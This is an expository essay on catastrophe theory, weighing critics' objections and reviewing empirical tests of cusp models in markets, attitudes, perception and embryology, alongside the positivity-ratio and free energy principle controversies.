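Some of the predictions people drew from cusps hold only for one choice of coordinates. This objection is perhaps the critics' most technical, and it is one of their best.

Divergence in the war model is a good example. Let s and n be two measured quantities, and suppose at first that s is the splitting factor and n is the normal factor, so that a = −s and b = n. As s rises from −3 to 3, two nations with n at 0.1 and −0.1 diverge, ending at about −1.75 and 1.75 respectively.

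Now suppose that b = n + s, with everything else the same. This is a smooth, reversible change of the controls, so the two versions are equivalent under the theorem. The new version still has jumps, hysteresis and a cusp point with two stable states on one side of it. But when s rises from −3 to 3, the nations end at about −2.11 and −2.09, which is practically the same policy. In this version s is no longer a pure splitting factor, but a modeler who hasn't measured anything can't know which version is correct.

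The same problem affected Zeeman's claim that an enraged dog will flee if its fear keeps rising, which depends on how one scales rage and fear. Other conclusions don't depend on the scaling. If the assumptions of the triangle argument hold, a dog that moves from furious but slightly afraid to terrified but slightly angry, with plenty of both emotions along the way, must pass through a region with two stable states. The coordinates objection therefore rules out reading predictions off the standard picture as though its axes were the real variables, but it doesn't refute a cusp model as a whole.

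### The stock market

The critics' objection to Zeeman's model of the stock market was much weaker. In *Nature*, they called the model "unscientific" because its trend-following chartists do not have rational expectations. People with rational expectations forecast as well as the available information allows, without systematic mistakes. Many economists in 1977 thought every acceptable model of a market should assume rational expectations.

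Rosser calls the objection to including irrational traders ridiculous in retrospect. Economists became more willing to include them after 1986, when Fischer Black discussed "noise traders" in his presidential address to the American Finance Association. The idea gained much more support after the Dow Jones index fell by 22 percent on October 19, 1987. Models that mix different kinds of traders are now common.

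The economist Roy Weintraub raised a different objection in 1983. He argued that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, meaning they would buy more of a stock simply because it cost more, and he cited George Stigler's view that no one had ever found a real example of such a curve. Rosser answers that a chartist's whole demand curve shifts outward as the price rises, which doesn't require the curve to slope upward. A buyer who sees a rising price as a sign of further rises may still prefer to pay less.

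Rosser is right on both points. They show that the critics rejected a plausible assumption about traders, but they aren't evidence for the cusp. The critics could have attacked a stranger feature of the model. Because its state variable is a rate of change, a market that rises by 1 percent every week is in equilibrium in the model, even though it would gain about 68 percent in a year.

### Can local data support a global form?

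Sussmann and Zahler also went too far in claiming that no local fit can confirm the shape of a whole surface. Stewart conceded that the same data can fit several shapes. Four points at the corners of a square, for example, fit a circle, a square and a pair of crossed diagonals equally well. But scientists can choose between these shapes by collecting more data where the shapes differ, and no scientist in any field has ever proved that a theory fits better than every other conceivable theory.

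A cusp can gain support in this way. Suppose an experimenter can measure a and b directly and finds jumps at b = ±2 when a = −3. The standard cusp predicts jumps at about b = ±5.66 when a = −6, while a rival model with straight boundaries from the same tip predicts b = ±4. If the experimenter sets a to −6 and sees jumps near ±5.7, the cusp has passed a test outside the range used to fit it. Relying on it at a = −100 would still be rash, as it would be with any curve that fits well over a limited range.

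Rosser also considers it petty to complain that some important papers first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings. The Gartree study appeared in an established journal, yet its model was among the weakest.

### How other mathematicians judged the dispute

The mathematicians who knew the theory best held mixed views of it. Smale (1978), reviewing Zeeman's collected papers, sided largely with the critics. He held that a good model begins with a close study of the thing being modeled, and that mathematical sophistication can't replace that study. Guckenheimer had objected to the use of time as a control four years before the controversy, yet he wrote one of the letters to *Nature* in support of the theory. Rosser counts Guckenheimer's 1978 article on the dispute among the more balanced accounts.

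Vladimir Arnold, the Russian mathematician who carried the classification of singularities much further than Thom, respected the mathematics but disliked many of its applications. In his book on the subject, he described a cusp model of scientists in which achievement depends on technique and enthusiasm. According to the model, great enthusiasm produces a genius if the technique is good and a maniac if it isn't. Arnold thought the defects of this model, and of many like it, were too obvious to need discussion. He also complained of mysticism, with some justification, since Thom had written that the theory favored a view of the world as a battle between "archetypes".

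In 1983 Thom wrote that the critics' main objection, that the models were inadequate for practical purposes, was "in essence well founded". He gave up little by agreeing, since he had never expected practical results, but his agreement left Zeeman to defend the testable models without him.

The charges fare very differently depending on the model and on what its author claimed for it.

| Charge | Holds against | Fails against |
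|---|---|---|
| The theorem does not justify the model | Cusps guessed from observed jumps | Cusps derived from physical laws, or from known behavior at the edges |
| No potential | Moods and other states that might oscillate | Systems shown to lose stability in one direction only |
| Time is not a proper control | Embryo models that depend on the order of events | Models with no time among the controls |
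| Vague variables | War | Territorial fish, where one can measure the distances |
| Spurious numbers | Gartree | Fitting cusps in general |
| Mere restatement | Sudden wars and delayed surrenders | Hysteresis predicted before anyone looked for it |
| Dependence on coordinates | Divergence, and which path leads to a jump | The number of stable states and the presence of a cusp point |
| Borrowed authority | Claims that every abrupt change is a catastrophe | Proposals of the cusp as a first guess to be tested |
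| Traders lack rational expectations | Nothing | The stock-market model |
| Local data cannot support a global form | Surfaces drawn through data already seen | Surfaces that predict new data correctly |

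## Which catastrophe models survived testing?

Behavioral models have mostly done badly in tests, while some biological models have done better than the critics of 1977 might have expected. Models generally lasted if someone could check their mechanism, or set their control variables, independently of the sudden jump that inspired them. Cusp models fitted to surveys and share prices have sometimes outperformed simpler models by wide margins, but in the best-known cases their advantage may have little to do with whether the system has two stable states.

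### Adding noise to the cusp

Thom's cusp puts every system exactly at an equilibrium, while real measurements scatter. Cobb dealt with this by adding random disturbances to the dynamics. In place of du/dt = −dV/du he wrote

du = −(dV/du) dt + σ dW,

where dW is a small random push and σ sets the strength of the pushes. Let f(u) be the density of the system's states, meaning how often it is found near each value of u. The slope of the potential carries the system toward the dips, at a rate of f × dV/du. The noise spreads it from crowded values to sparse ones, at a rate of (σ²/2) × df/du. In the long run the two flows cancel, which gives

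f(u) ∝ exp(−2V(u)/σ²).

Dips in the potential become peaks in the density, and the ridge between them becomes a valley. In the cusp potential with a = −3 and b = 0, the ridge is 2.25 above the dips, so with σ = 1 each peak is about 90 times as high as the valley.

To fit this to data, Cobb let a and b each be a weighted sum of things the researcher has measured, and looked for the weights that make the observations most probable. *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2009) provided free software for this and explained how to judge the result. The cusp should beat both a linear regression and a logistic curve. A logistic curve is S-shaped and can be arbitrarily steep, but it gives only one value for each setting of the controls, so it can imitate a jump without any bifurcation. The models are usually compared by the Akaike information criterion (AIC),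 where a lower score is better. The score falls as the fit improves and rises with each adjustable weight.

Even a clearly better fit doesn't establish hysteresis, because the long-run density doesn't depend on where a system started. At b = 1 the upper state is still stable, but with σ = 1 its peak is only about a thousandth as high as the lower one. Given enough time, nearly all systems end up in the lower state, even those that started in the upper one, as under the Maxwell convention. Grasman and colleagues accept that a fitted catastrophe model "remains unconvincing" without both separate evidence of features such as hysteresis and a theory that gives some reason to expect a potential.

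Some other ways of fitting a cusp were much worse. Stephen Guastello's method predicts the change between two measurements partly from the first of them. If both measurements are random, a high first score will usually be followed by a fall, because the second score is likely to be nearer the average, and the first score alone accounts for half the variance in the change. Grasman and colleagues report that Guastello explained 55 percent of the variance when he used random numbers, and that he concluded that random numbers conform to a catastrophe. A simpler conclusion is that explaining that much variance with this method is no evidence for a cusp.

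### Peaks that depend on the scale

Cobb's method has a subtler problem. Thom's classification survives any smooth, reversible change of variables, but the number of peaks in a density doesn't.

Suppose that people's support for a policy, u, follows a bell curve with a single peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 2. We can convert each person's support into the chance z that they would vote for the policy, using z = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This scale squeezes strong opinions together near 0 and 1, so the density of z has two peaks, at about 2 percent and 98 percent, each nearly twice as high as the middle. A researcher would therefore find two kinds of people by asking about voting but only one by asking about strength of feeling, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

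Wagenmakers, Molenaar and colleagues (2005), in *Transformation Invariant Stochastic Catastrophe Theory*, remedied this by multiplying the density by the local strength of the noise. Squeezing the scale raises the density and shrinks the random movements by the same factor, so their product stays the same. In the example, random movements are about 12 times smaller near z = 0.98 than at the middle. After the multiplication, the original single peak replaces the two.

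One can estimate this product by counting how often a series of measurements crosses each level. This requires many measurements of the same system over time, so the remedy doesn't work for surveys that question each person only once.

### Dutch opinions on profit-sharing

Probably the best-known fit of a catastrophe model to attitudes comes from such a survey. In *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003) proposed looking first for signs such as jumps and hysteresis, then fitting Cobb's model. Some 3,000 Dutch respondents had answered, on a five-point scale, whether the government should force companies to share profits with workers as much as with shareholders. Political orientation, from left to right, was the main normal factor. Involvement in politics was the splitting factor, on the idea that involved people must take a side while others can stay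 in the middle.

Grasman and colleagues refitted the best model to data from the 1,387 respondents in the original analysis. The table gives the AIC values from the refit and for two stock market periods. These values are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Cusp | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch attitudes | 3,624 | 3,955 | 3,998 |
| US share returns, 1987–88 | 629 | 830 | 1,334 |
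| US share returns, 2001–02 | 615 | 499 | 1,531 |

The fitted cusp model puts only 52 of the 1,387 people in the attitude data, under 4 percent, in the region with two stable states. Cobb had suggested requiring at least 10 percent. Grasman and colleagues consider that threshold somewhat arbitrary and prefer to compare the cusp with the logistic curve, over which its lead looks overwhelming. But for those 52 people to account for the whole lead, the cusp would have to make each of their answers roughly 25 times as probable as the logistic curve does.

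More likely, most of the lead comes from the other 1,335. Nearly all of them fall where the cusp has a single, lopsided peak. Answers that cluster toward one end of a five-point scale also have that shape, and a regression with bell-shaped errors can't reproduce it. So the cusp may have fit better largely because its curve is flexible.

The data also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, since a mixture of lifelong supporters and opponents could produce the same data. To find hysteresis, researchers would have to follow the same people as their circumstances changed and then changed back.

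### Two stock-market crashes

Barunik and Vosvrda had a better design in one respect, because they included a case in which the cusp ought to fail. They thought the crash of October 1987 came from inside the market, as in Zeeman's model, while the fall in September 2001 followed a terrorist attack. They fitted the cusp to daily S&P 500 returns for the two-year period around each event. They expected the normal factor to be the trading volume in rising shares divided by the volume in falling shares. They expected the splitting factor to be the ratio of put to call options (roughly, bets on a fall to bets on a rise), which they took as a measure of speculation.

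As they had hoped, the best of their 16 cusp models did better than the logistic curve for 1987–88 and worse for 2001–02. In a separate test, the estimated chance of at least one bifurcation point was 75 percent in the first period and 26 percent in the second, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

Their table of models gives Zeeman less support. With the splitting factor held constant, a cusp scores 644 on the 1987–88 data, compared with 830 for the logistic curve. Letting the options ratio control the splitting factor improves the cusp's score only to 639. So nearly all of the cusp's advantage is unrelated to speculation, which was supposed to cause the instability. The weight on the options ratio is also negative. If a higher ratio does mean more speculation, speculation made two states less likely, the opposite of what Zeeman proposed.

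The normal factor is doubtful too. When the index plunges, most trading that day is in falling shares more or less by definition, so the volume ratio is close to a second measurement of the return. The dog model had the same defect, because bared teeth are close to a second measurement of the behavior they were meant to explain.

Barunik and Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, extended the work to almost 27 years of the same index. Cobb's density requires σ to stay constant, but market volatility changes over time. They therefore divided each day's return by that day's volatility, which they estimated from price changes every five minutes. The logistic curve fit the raw returns much better than the cusp did, but the cusp fit the adjusted returns better.

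Part of this could be an effect of the adjustment. If all of a day's movement came in one five-minute interval, the return divided by its volatility would be exactly 1 or −1, however large the movement. The adjusted returns from many such days would form two peaks with nothing in between. Ordinary trading days, with about 78 intervals, are far from that extreme, but days with one large burst of movement are closer to it, and those days are of most interest here.

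The cusp's advantage didn't last, either. When Barunik and Kukacka refitted the models to successive half-year periods, the cusp fitted better until 2003, then equally well or worse until about 2009. In most of these periods they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak. The two models fitted the 2008 crash about equally well, and Barunik and Kukacka suggested that the large falls that year might have come from outside the stock market, in housing.

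A crash that the cusp fits poorly may have had an external cause, but it's risky to infer that cause from the poor fit, because then no crash could count against the cusp. The attack of 2001 avoids this problem because everyone agrees that it came from outside the market, whatever model they prefer. Economists have kept Zeeman's idea of a mixture of traders, but the evidence for his cusp is thin.

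### Children, clay and moving dots

Laboratory psychologists are in a better position because they can change the controls themselves. Van der Maas and Molenaar's *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* applied the cusp to Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. In one of Piaget's tasks, a child agrees that two balls of clay weigh the same, then watches an adult roll one into a sausage. Younger children say that the sausage is now heavier, while older children say that the weights are still equal. Piaget saw this change as part of a general move to a new stage of reasoning.

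Van der Maas (2024) reviewed more than twenty years of this research in *Complex systems research in Psychology* and called it "debatable" whether the work had proved Piaget right. Children seem to learn each task rather suddenly. But they may understand that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change the number two years before they understand the equivalent fact about volume, and a general change of stage should bring both at about the same time. A cusp might therefore describe how a child learns one task without being evidence for a stage.

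The cusp model has fared better in perception. If dots flash alternately at opposite corners of a rectangle, people see them move either up and down or from side to side, and hardly ever anything in between. An experimenter can slowly stretch the rectangle, then shrink it again, and note when the viewer's perception switches. *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion* (Ploeger et al., 2002) proposed cusp models for two experiments on apparent motion. Several earlier studies of apparent motion had found hysteresis, meaning that the switch comes later in each direction, and so at different rectangle shapes. Experimenters have to rule out slow button-pressing, which also delays the recorded switch in both directions. If they change the rectangle more slowly, it changes less during the button-press delay, but real hysteresis largely remains, unless the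 sweep is so slow that random fluctuations cause the switch first.

Researchers still use the cusp to model perception. In *Cascades Across the Visual Field*, van der Meer, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use it as the core of their model of how perceiving one ambiguous figure affects the perception of another. Elsewhere in psychology, *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) lists applications to depression and attitudes as well, but attributes the cusp's limited practical use to difficulties in fitting and comparing models.

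### The clock and the wavefront

The most successful model that Zeeman helped develop concerns vertebrate embryos. Early in development, the tissue on either side of the future spinal cord divides into blocks called somites, which later form vertebrae and muscles. They appear one pair after another from head to tail. The number of somites varies little within a species, and an unusually small embryo still forms about the normal number, but each somite is smaller.

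In 1976 the embryologist Jonathan Cooke and Zeeman proposed that a wavefront sweeps slowly from head to tail, and that each cell changes abruptly when the front reaches it. In their model, all the cells also share a clock, an internal oscillation that alternately holds back and permits the change. Cells therefore change in batches, one for each tick, and each batch forms a somite. The length of a somite is the speed of the front multiplied by the period of the clock. The number of somites is the time the front takes to cross the body divided by that period. If the front takes 75 hours and the clock ticks every 90 minutes, the embryo makes 50 somites, whether its body is long or short.

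Nobody had seen such a clock until 1997, when Isabel Palmeirim, Olivier Pourquié and their colleagues found one in chick embryos. They cut embryos in half lengthwise, preserved one half at once and kept the other alive a little longer. The two halves showed different patterns of activity in a gene called *c-hairy1*. By varying the delay, they worked out that the gene switches on and off every 90 minutes, which is also how long a chick embryo takes to form each new pair of somites.

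This was a success for the model, which had predicted an oscillation long before anyone knew where to look for one. But little of that success belongs to catastrophe theory, since the theory describes systems that settle at a point, and a clock never does. The wavefront did come from catastrophe theory. Zeeman had earlier used the cusp to argue that a boundary between tissues would move as a wave before coming to rest, and in the joint model the cells' abrupt change is a catastrophe in Thom's sense.

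Biologists later found good evidence for a moving front as well. In 2001 Pourquié's group showed that a growth factor, FGF8, is most concentrated near the tail and that its gradient retreats as the body lengthens. When they implanted beads soaked in FGF8, the somites nearby came out smaller. However, cells that respond when the concentration falls below a threshold would also produce a moving front, even without two stable states. Albert Goldbeter and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the cells do have two stable states, which would make the switch a fold. One could test this by lowering the signal until a cell switches and then restoring it to slightly above the threshold. A cell with two stable states should stay switched.

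Zeeman's mathematics probably helped him think of the front, and it deserves some credit for that, but the clock would have been just as good an idea without Thom's theorem.

### Landscapes for cells

Recent work on cell fate comes closest to reviving Thom's own program. A realistic model of a gene network has far more parameters than any experiment can determine. *A geometrical perspective on development* (Raju and Siggia, 2023) reviews an alternative that leaves out most of the genes and models the shape of Waddington's landscape directly, with as few parameters as possible.

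*Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (Rand, Raju and colleagues, 2021) provides the mathematical basis. It owes as much to Smale as to Thom, because it builds on work by Smale and others on structurally stable systems with a finite number of resting points and cycles. Such a system always has a quantity that decreases as it moves. If it has no cycles, it is nearly a gradient system, given a suitable choice of how to measure distance in the state space. Thom assumed a potential, but the paper derives one from more basic assumptions about the dynamics, which answers much of the old complaint that biological models had no potential.

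Rand and colleagues also needed events that aren't on Thom's list. Suppose a cell can leave state A over a pass, and the path down leads to state B. A change in chemical signals can redirect the path to state C, even though none of the three dips has moved or disappeared. Thom's theorem doesn't cover this event, called a heteroclinic flip, because no equilibria merge. The flip matters in an embryo because it determines which tissue a cell joins.

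Their conclusion that Waddington's picture is "literally true" is still too strong for embryos in general, because they exclude cycles, which they call entirely plausible for development. The result doesn't cover cells about to form somites, for example, because those cells contain a clock.

These models have done well in tests. In 2017 Francis Corson and Eric Siggia fitted one to the worm *C. elegans*, in which a few cells each take one of three fates as the vulva forms. The controls were the strengths of two known signals, so the model mapped which fates a cell could take at each combination and which changes of fate should be impossible. In 2022 Meritxell Sáez and colleagues combined catastrophe theory with modern statistics to build a landscape that predicted the fates of stem cells exposed to different combinations of signals. Zeeman had wanted to do something like this with rage and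 fear, but he couldn't set their levels the way biologists can add a measured dose of a signal to a dish.

The newest work uses measurements of many genes or proteins in single cells. In 2025 M. Fontaine, M. J. Delás and colleagues used such data to build predictive models of neural development, and D. J. Cislo and colleagues set out to reconstruct Waddington's landscape directly from data. These methods are somewhat less simple than the older ones but more closely linked to actual genes.

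They also share a limit with Cobb's method. Measuring a cell this way usually destroys it, so researchers see a population at various moments rather than the path of any one cell. For example, the system dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y spirals toward the center and has no potential when distance is measured in the ordinary way. With equal noise in both directions, a population of such systems settles into a round cloud, exactly the same one that forms when states move straight toward the center at the same rate. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by following individual cells or by measuring the population before it settles, which is one reason Rand and colleagues stress time-lapse data.

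Other recent work casts doubt on the idea that a cell's landscape is fixed. *Epigenetic feedback reshapes dynamical landscapes in gene regulatory networks* (2025) concerns slow changes within the cell that alter its landscape, and *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes* (2026) adds signals between cells. If neighboring cells help shape each other's landscapes, the signals between them are no longer outside controls, and the modeler may need a single landscape for the whole tissue.

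### Known mechanisms and two exceptions

In optics and in one famous case from ecology, researchers could establish the dynamics without inferring them from the jumps. In optics, the travel time of light supplies the function whose singularities are caustics. The ecological case is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that periodically strips the forests of eastern Canada. Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling modeled its outbreaks in 1978, starting from how fast the insects breed, how much foliage there is, and how many caterpillars birds can eat before they are full. Sudden outbreaks and hysteresis follow from these. Ecologists can study how much the birds eat in years without an outbreak, so they could find the model wrong even if it reproduced past outbreaks well.

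Cell landscapes and experiments on perception fall between these cases and the fits to surveys, because investigators guess the potential but set the controls themselves. For Dutch attitudes, share prices and unrest at Gartree prison, investigators had neither a known mechanism nor controls they could set.

Two cases don't fit this pattern neatly. Psychologists could design their own tests of Piaget's stages, and the stage theory still came out doubtful. This exception is the less serious one, since a good test can count against a theory. The clock and wavefront model is harder to fit, because in 1976 Cooke and Zeeman didn't know the mechanism and couldn't set the clock. But they did predict an oscillation inside the cells, in step with somite formation, and biologists could look for it without accepting the rest of the model.

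## Has the same mistake been charged against other mathematical theories of behavior?

Critics have made similar charges at least twice since 2000. One target was the number 2.9013, which two researchers took to be the line dividing people who flourish from those who languish. That dispute ended with the withdrawal of the mathematics. The other target is the free energy principle, a general account of living things that many neuroscientists still use. This dispute is harder to judge, partly because the principle's defenders say it isn't the kind of claim an experiment could refute.

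### Where 2.9013 came from

In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada, who had studied business teams, proposed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They applied the same limits to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking*, traced the lower number to its source.

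In the 1990s Losada had studied 60 teams of eight people while observers behind one-way mirrors classified what they said. He counted the statistically significant links between team members' behavior, and reported averages of 32 links for high-performing teams, 22 for medium ones and 18 for poor ones. He then modeled the teams with three equations that Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection in a fluid:

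dX/dt = σ(Y − X), dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ, dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

In the fluid, r measures the tendency to convect. Losada set r equal to the number of links in a team. For σ and b he used 10 and 8/3, which Lorenz had taken from an earlier paper that chose them for illustration. With these values and a moderate r, the system can settle at either of two resting states. Both lose their stability at

r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1) ≈ 24.74,

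and above that the state wanders chaotically around a butterfly-shaped attractor, which has nothing to do with Thom's butterfly. Fredrickson and Losada identified the chaos with flourishing. To convert r into a ratio of emotions, they used a formula from a 2004 paper by Losada and Emily Heaphy, which amounts to (r − 17)/b. Putting in the critical r gives 2.9013.

The 17 is one more than 16, the value at which Losada started one of the variables in his computer simulation. A starting value has no effect on where the resting states lose their stability, but if he had started at 10, the same formula would have put the threshold at 5.15. The threshold also depends on σ, which was set to 10. Brown and colleagues remarked that if humans had eight fingers on each hand, someone might have picked 16, which would make the threshold about 4.17.

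The formula gave ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three kinds of team, close to the 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363 that Losada reported. Brown and colleagues thought the offset and scaling had been added afterwards to produce the match. The match is also closer than one would expect, because the numbers of links were rounded averages. Rounding alone could shift each prediction by up to 0.19, but the largest discrepancy is 0.02.

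Brown and colleagues also listed what a modeler must show before applying equations like these. The variables need clear definitions and must change smoothly. Chance and factors outside the model must have little influence on them, and their rates of change must depend only on their present values. The modeler must then justify the particular equations. Guessing the equations is acceptable if strong data later support them. Losada neither justified his equations nor supported them with such data, and none of the three papers presented measurements of X, Y and Z over time. His model also implied that anything said earlier in a meeting affects people only through the current values of three variables.

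### What Fredrickson withdrew and kept

Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, did not defend the mathematics, saying she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so alone. Losada declined to reply in the journal but told The Daily Tar Heel (2013) that new data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3. A correction withdrew the model and its predictions. The 2004 paper later received a formal warning to readers, according to Retraction Watch's *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*.

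Fredrickson kept the claim that, for the ratio of positive to negative emotions, "higher is better, within bounds". Like catastrophe theory's defenders in 1980, she warned against throwing out the baby with the bathwater. The 2005 study's data supported the claim she kept. Flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 in one sample and 3.4 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 for the rest. The critics never disputed that a higher ratio tends to go with better outcomes.

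But she also wrote that the existence of a tipping point deserved further testing, and the evidence was already against one. Two averages on either side of 2.9 are compatible with a gradual relationship. In *The persistence of wishful thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) used the published statistics to estimate that about 36 percent of the students who weren't flourishing had ratios above 2.9013.

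They also reexamined a study of 595 Portuguese retail workers, in which creativity seemed to level off at high ratios of positive to negative emotions. Most of the leveling off disappeared when they replaced the ratio with the share of all emotions that were positive. Going from a ratio of 1 to 3 raises that share from 50 to 75 percent, while going from 3 to 5 raises it only to 83 percent. A straight line on one scale therefore curves on the other, much as the number of peaks in a cusp model's density can depend on the scale.

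The error lasted for eight years. In *Physics envy in psychology*, Sokal (2015) recalled that Nick Brown, then a part-time master's student, emailed him about it in 2011. *American Psychologist* rejected their critique after ten days, then reversed its decision three hours after they appealed. Sokal wondered why nobody had objected sooner, but the mathematician Andrés Navas had published a similar, shorter criticism in French in 2011, which Brown and colleagues learned of only later. Catastrophe theory attracted expert criticism faster, probably because many mathematicians were already following Thom and Zeeman, whereas few readers of a psychology journal could check a calculation with the Lorenz equations.

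### From an attracting set to inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston began developing the free energy principle in the mid-2000s. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) introduces it with the question "if things exist, what must they do?", which reverses the question biologists often ask about what things must do in order to exist. The usual argument can be outlined in five steps.

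1. An organism keeps returning to a limited range of states, so we can describe it as a noisy system with an attracting set. Let p be the long-run probability of finding the system in a given state.
2. Define a state's surprisal as −ln p, which is low for common states and high for rare ones. The system's average motion then has two parts, one that reduces surprisal and one that circulates without changing it.
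3. Divide the states into internal states, external states and a "Markov blanket" between them, made up of sensory and active states. Once we know the state of the blanket, the internal states give no further information about the external ones.
4. Each state of the blanket has an average internal state and an average external state that go with it. If each average internal state is paired with only one average external state, we can read the first as an estimate of the second.
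5. On average, the internal and active states then move as if to reduce free energy, which is surprisal plus a measure of the estimate's error. Statisticians reduce the same quantity to approximate Bayesian inference, so the organism appears to infer what is outside it and to act accordingly.

The second step is closely related to Cobb's noisy cusp, where the surprisal is 2V/σ² plus a constant. But Cobb started from the potential V, while Friston starts from the probabilities and derives something that resembles a potential. This largely avoids the old complaint that models of behavior had no potential. A system that spirals in toward a center has no potential of the kind Thom assumed, but it still has a surprisal. Its motion combines a pull toward the center, which reduces surprisal, with a rotation around the center.

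However, surprisal calculated from where a system spends its time can't explain why the system spends its time there. A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking also has a surprisal, which is lowest at the bottom.

### The technical objections

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined mainly the early versions of the argument. They found that different papers defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways, and that rewriting the equations of motion required unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original central result. They concluded that interpreting this result as Bayesian inference was not sufficiently justified, but they did not conclude that the general idea was hopeless. Friston, who had commented on a draft, replied with two colleagues in 2021 that the observations concerned an early formulation.

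Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), tested newer versions of the argument on weakly coupled linear systems with noise, which are about the simplest available. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. Roughly, the system and its surroundings had to influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for a living thing. They also objected that the argument confuses the average of many rates of change with the rate of change of an average.

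A house illustrates both problems. Suppose the outdoor air warms a wall and the wall warms a room, with each temperature following the one before it at a rate of 1 per hour. The air temperature fluctuates randomly and tends to return to its average at the same rate. The wall physically separates the air from the room, but it isn't a Markov blanket. If the wall is equally warm on two days, the day with the warmer room probably has colder air, because the wall has probably been cooling.

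When the wall is 4 degrees above its average, the room is, on average, 3 degrees above its own and warming at 1 degree per hour. But the wall is as likely to be cooling as warming, so the average room temperature that goes with the wall's temperature isn't changing on average. The room therefore doesn't follow the average that step 4 treats as an estimate.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that the derivations were largely correct but denied that they were fatal to the principle. He conjectured that it would work better if it used the probabilities of whole histories instead of momentary states. That would help with the house, because once we know the wall's full temperature history, the room adds no information about the air. But the probabilities of an animal's possible histories would be far harder to estimate than those of its states.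 Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discussed the ambiguity about averages, disputed the critics' treatment of surprisal and free energy, and said the critique had improved their understanding of the principle's scope.

### Whose blanket is it?

Even if the mathematics works, it's unclear whether a Markov blanket is a real boundary. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term. The original blankets, which the paper calls "Pearl blankets" after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for simplifying a statistical model. In work on the free energy principle, the term seems to refer to actual boundaries between organisms and their environments. A modeler can change a Pearl blanket by adding or removing variables, without changing anything in the organism, so it takes an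 additional argument to show that the blanket is a real boundary. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, summarized the paper's argument in a blog post of the same name.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the two uses lie on a continuum, but they agreed that it's dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from a modeling tool. Another commentary, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), argued that the criticism hadn't gone far enough, because even if one accepts the newer kind of blanket, it may not do what the principle's proponents want it to do.

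### A principle or a theory?

Defenders of the free energy principle often reply that critics expect the wrong thing of it. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in mechanics, on which Thom had modeled his account of finality. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats the comparison and says that the free energy principle "is not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave".

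The reply is correct as mathematics, since no experiment can refute a theorem. Both works add that the principle may be falsifiable insofar as its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena. That qualification matters more than the reply, because the main question is whether cells, brains and animals meet the theorem's conditions. The comparison with mechanics has the same weakness as Thom's, since nobody can write down a cat's surprisal without first making assumptions about how the cat behaves.

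Researchers can make such assumptions and test them. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues fitted a model based on the principle to the early responses of cultured rat neurons, then used it to predict how the neurons would learn to distinguish two hidden signals. The predictions did well, and they could have failed. But failure would naturally have been taken as evidence against this model rather than against the principle.

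### Comparing the three cases

These critics don't seem to have compared their targets with catastrophe theory. Brown and colleagues don't mention it in their 2013 critique. The blanket paper's title recalls the 1977 headline in *Science*, but both may have borrowed from the same fairy tale. Stephen Guastello, who had defended catastrophe theory in 1981, does link the disputes. In a 2014 comment on the positivity ratio, he argued that researchers can test nonlinear models in psychology with data collected over time. In *Positive psychology and romantic scientism*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) agreed, but took no position on his particular tests.

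| | Catastrophe models of behavior | Positivity ratio | Free energy principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone check the mathematical conditions? | Seldom; modelers usually assumed a potential | Not before publication; critics found almost none satisfied | Yes, in simple systems, where they often failed |
| Did anyone measure the variables independently? | Seldom; bared teeth served as both cause and effect | Emotions and flourishing, yes; X, Y and Z, no | The principle doesn't specify any; particular models can |
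| Could it have failed? | Some models could, such as the territorial fish | Yes, and the threshold did | The principle, no; particular models, yes |

The positivity ratio does better on the second point than one might expect. Fredrickson and Losada identified flourishing students with one questionnaire and measured their emotions with separate daily reports, so their own statistics could count against the threshold even though its derivation was worthless. On the same point, Spector and Graham (2022) objected that the free energy principle, as the blanket paper presents it, doesn't identify the variables needed to understand how the brain works.

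The positivity ratio most closely resembles the Gartree study, which also attached numbers to a borrowed form without justifying them. The free energy principle is closer to Thom's own work, since both describe purposive behavior very generally and leave predictions to more specific models. But Friston's critics could examine explicit equations and construct counterexamples, which Thom's account of the hungry predator never allowed.

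## How do attractors enter definitions of goal-directedness and optimization?

Friston starts from the states an organism keeps returning to. Decades earlier, scientists and philosophers had tried a simpler approach, defining a system's goal as the state it converges to. This definition requires neither a mind nor a cause in the future. But it also seems to give a goal to every marble that settles in a bowl, and much of the later debate has been about whether to exclude such cases or accept that the marble has a goal.

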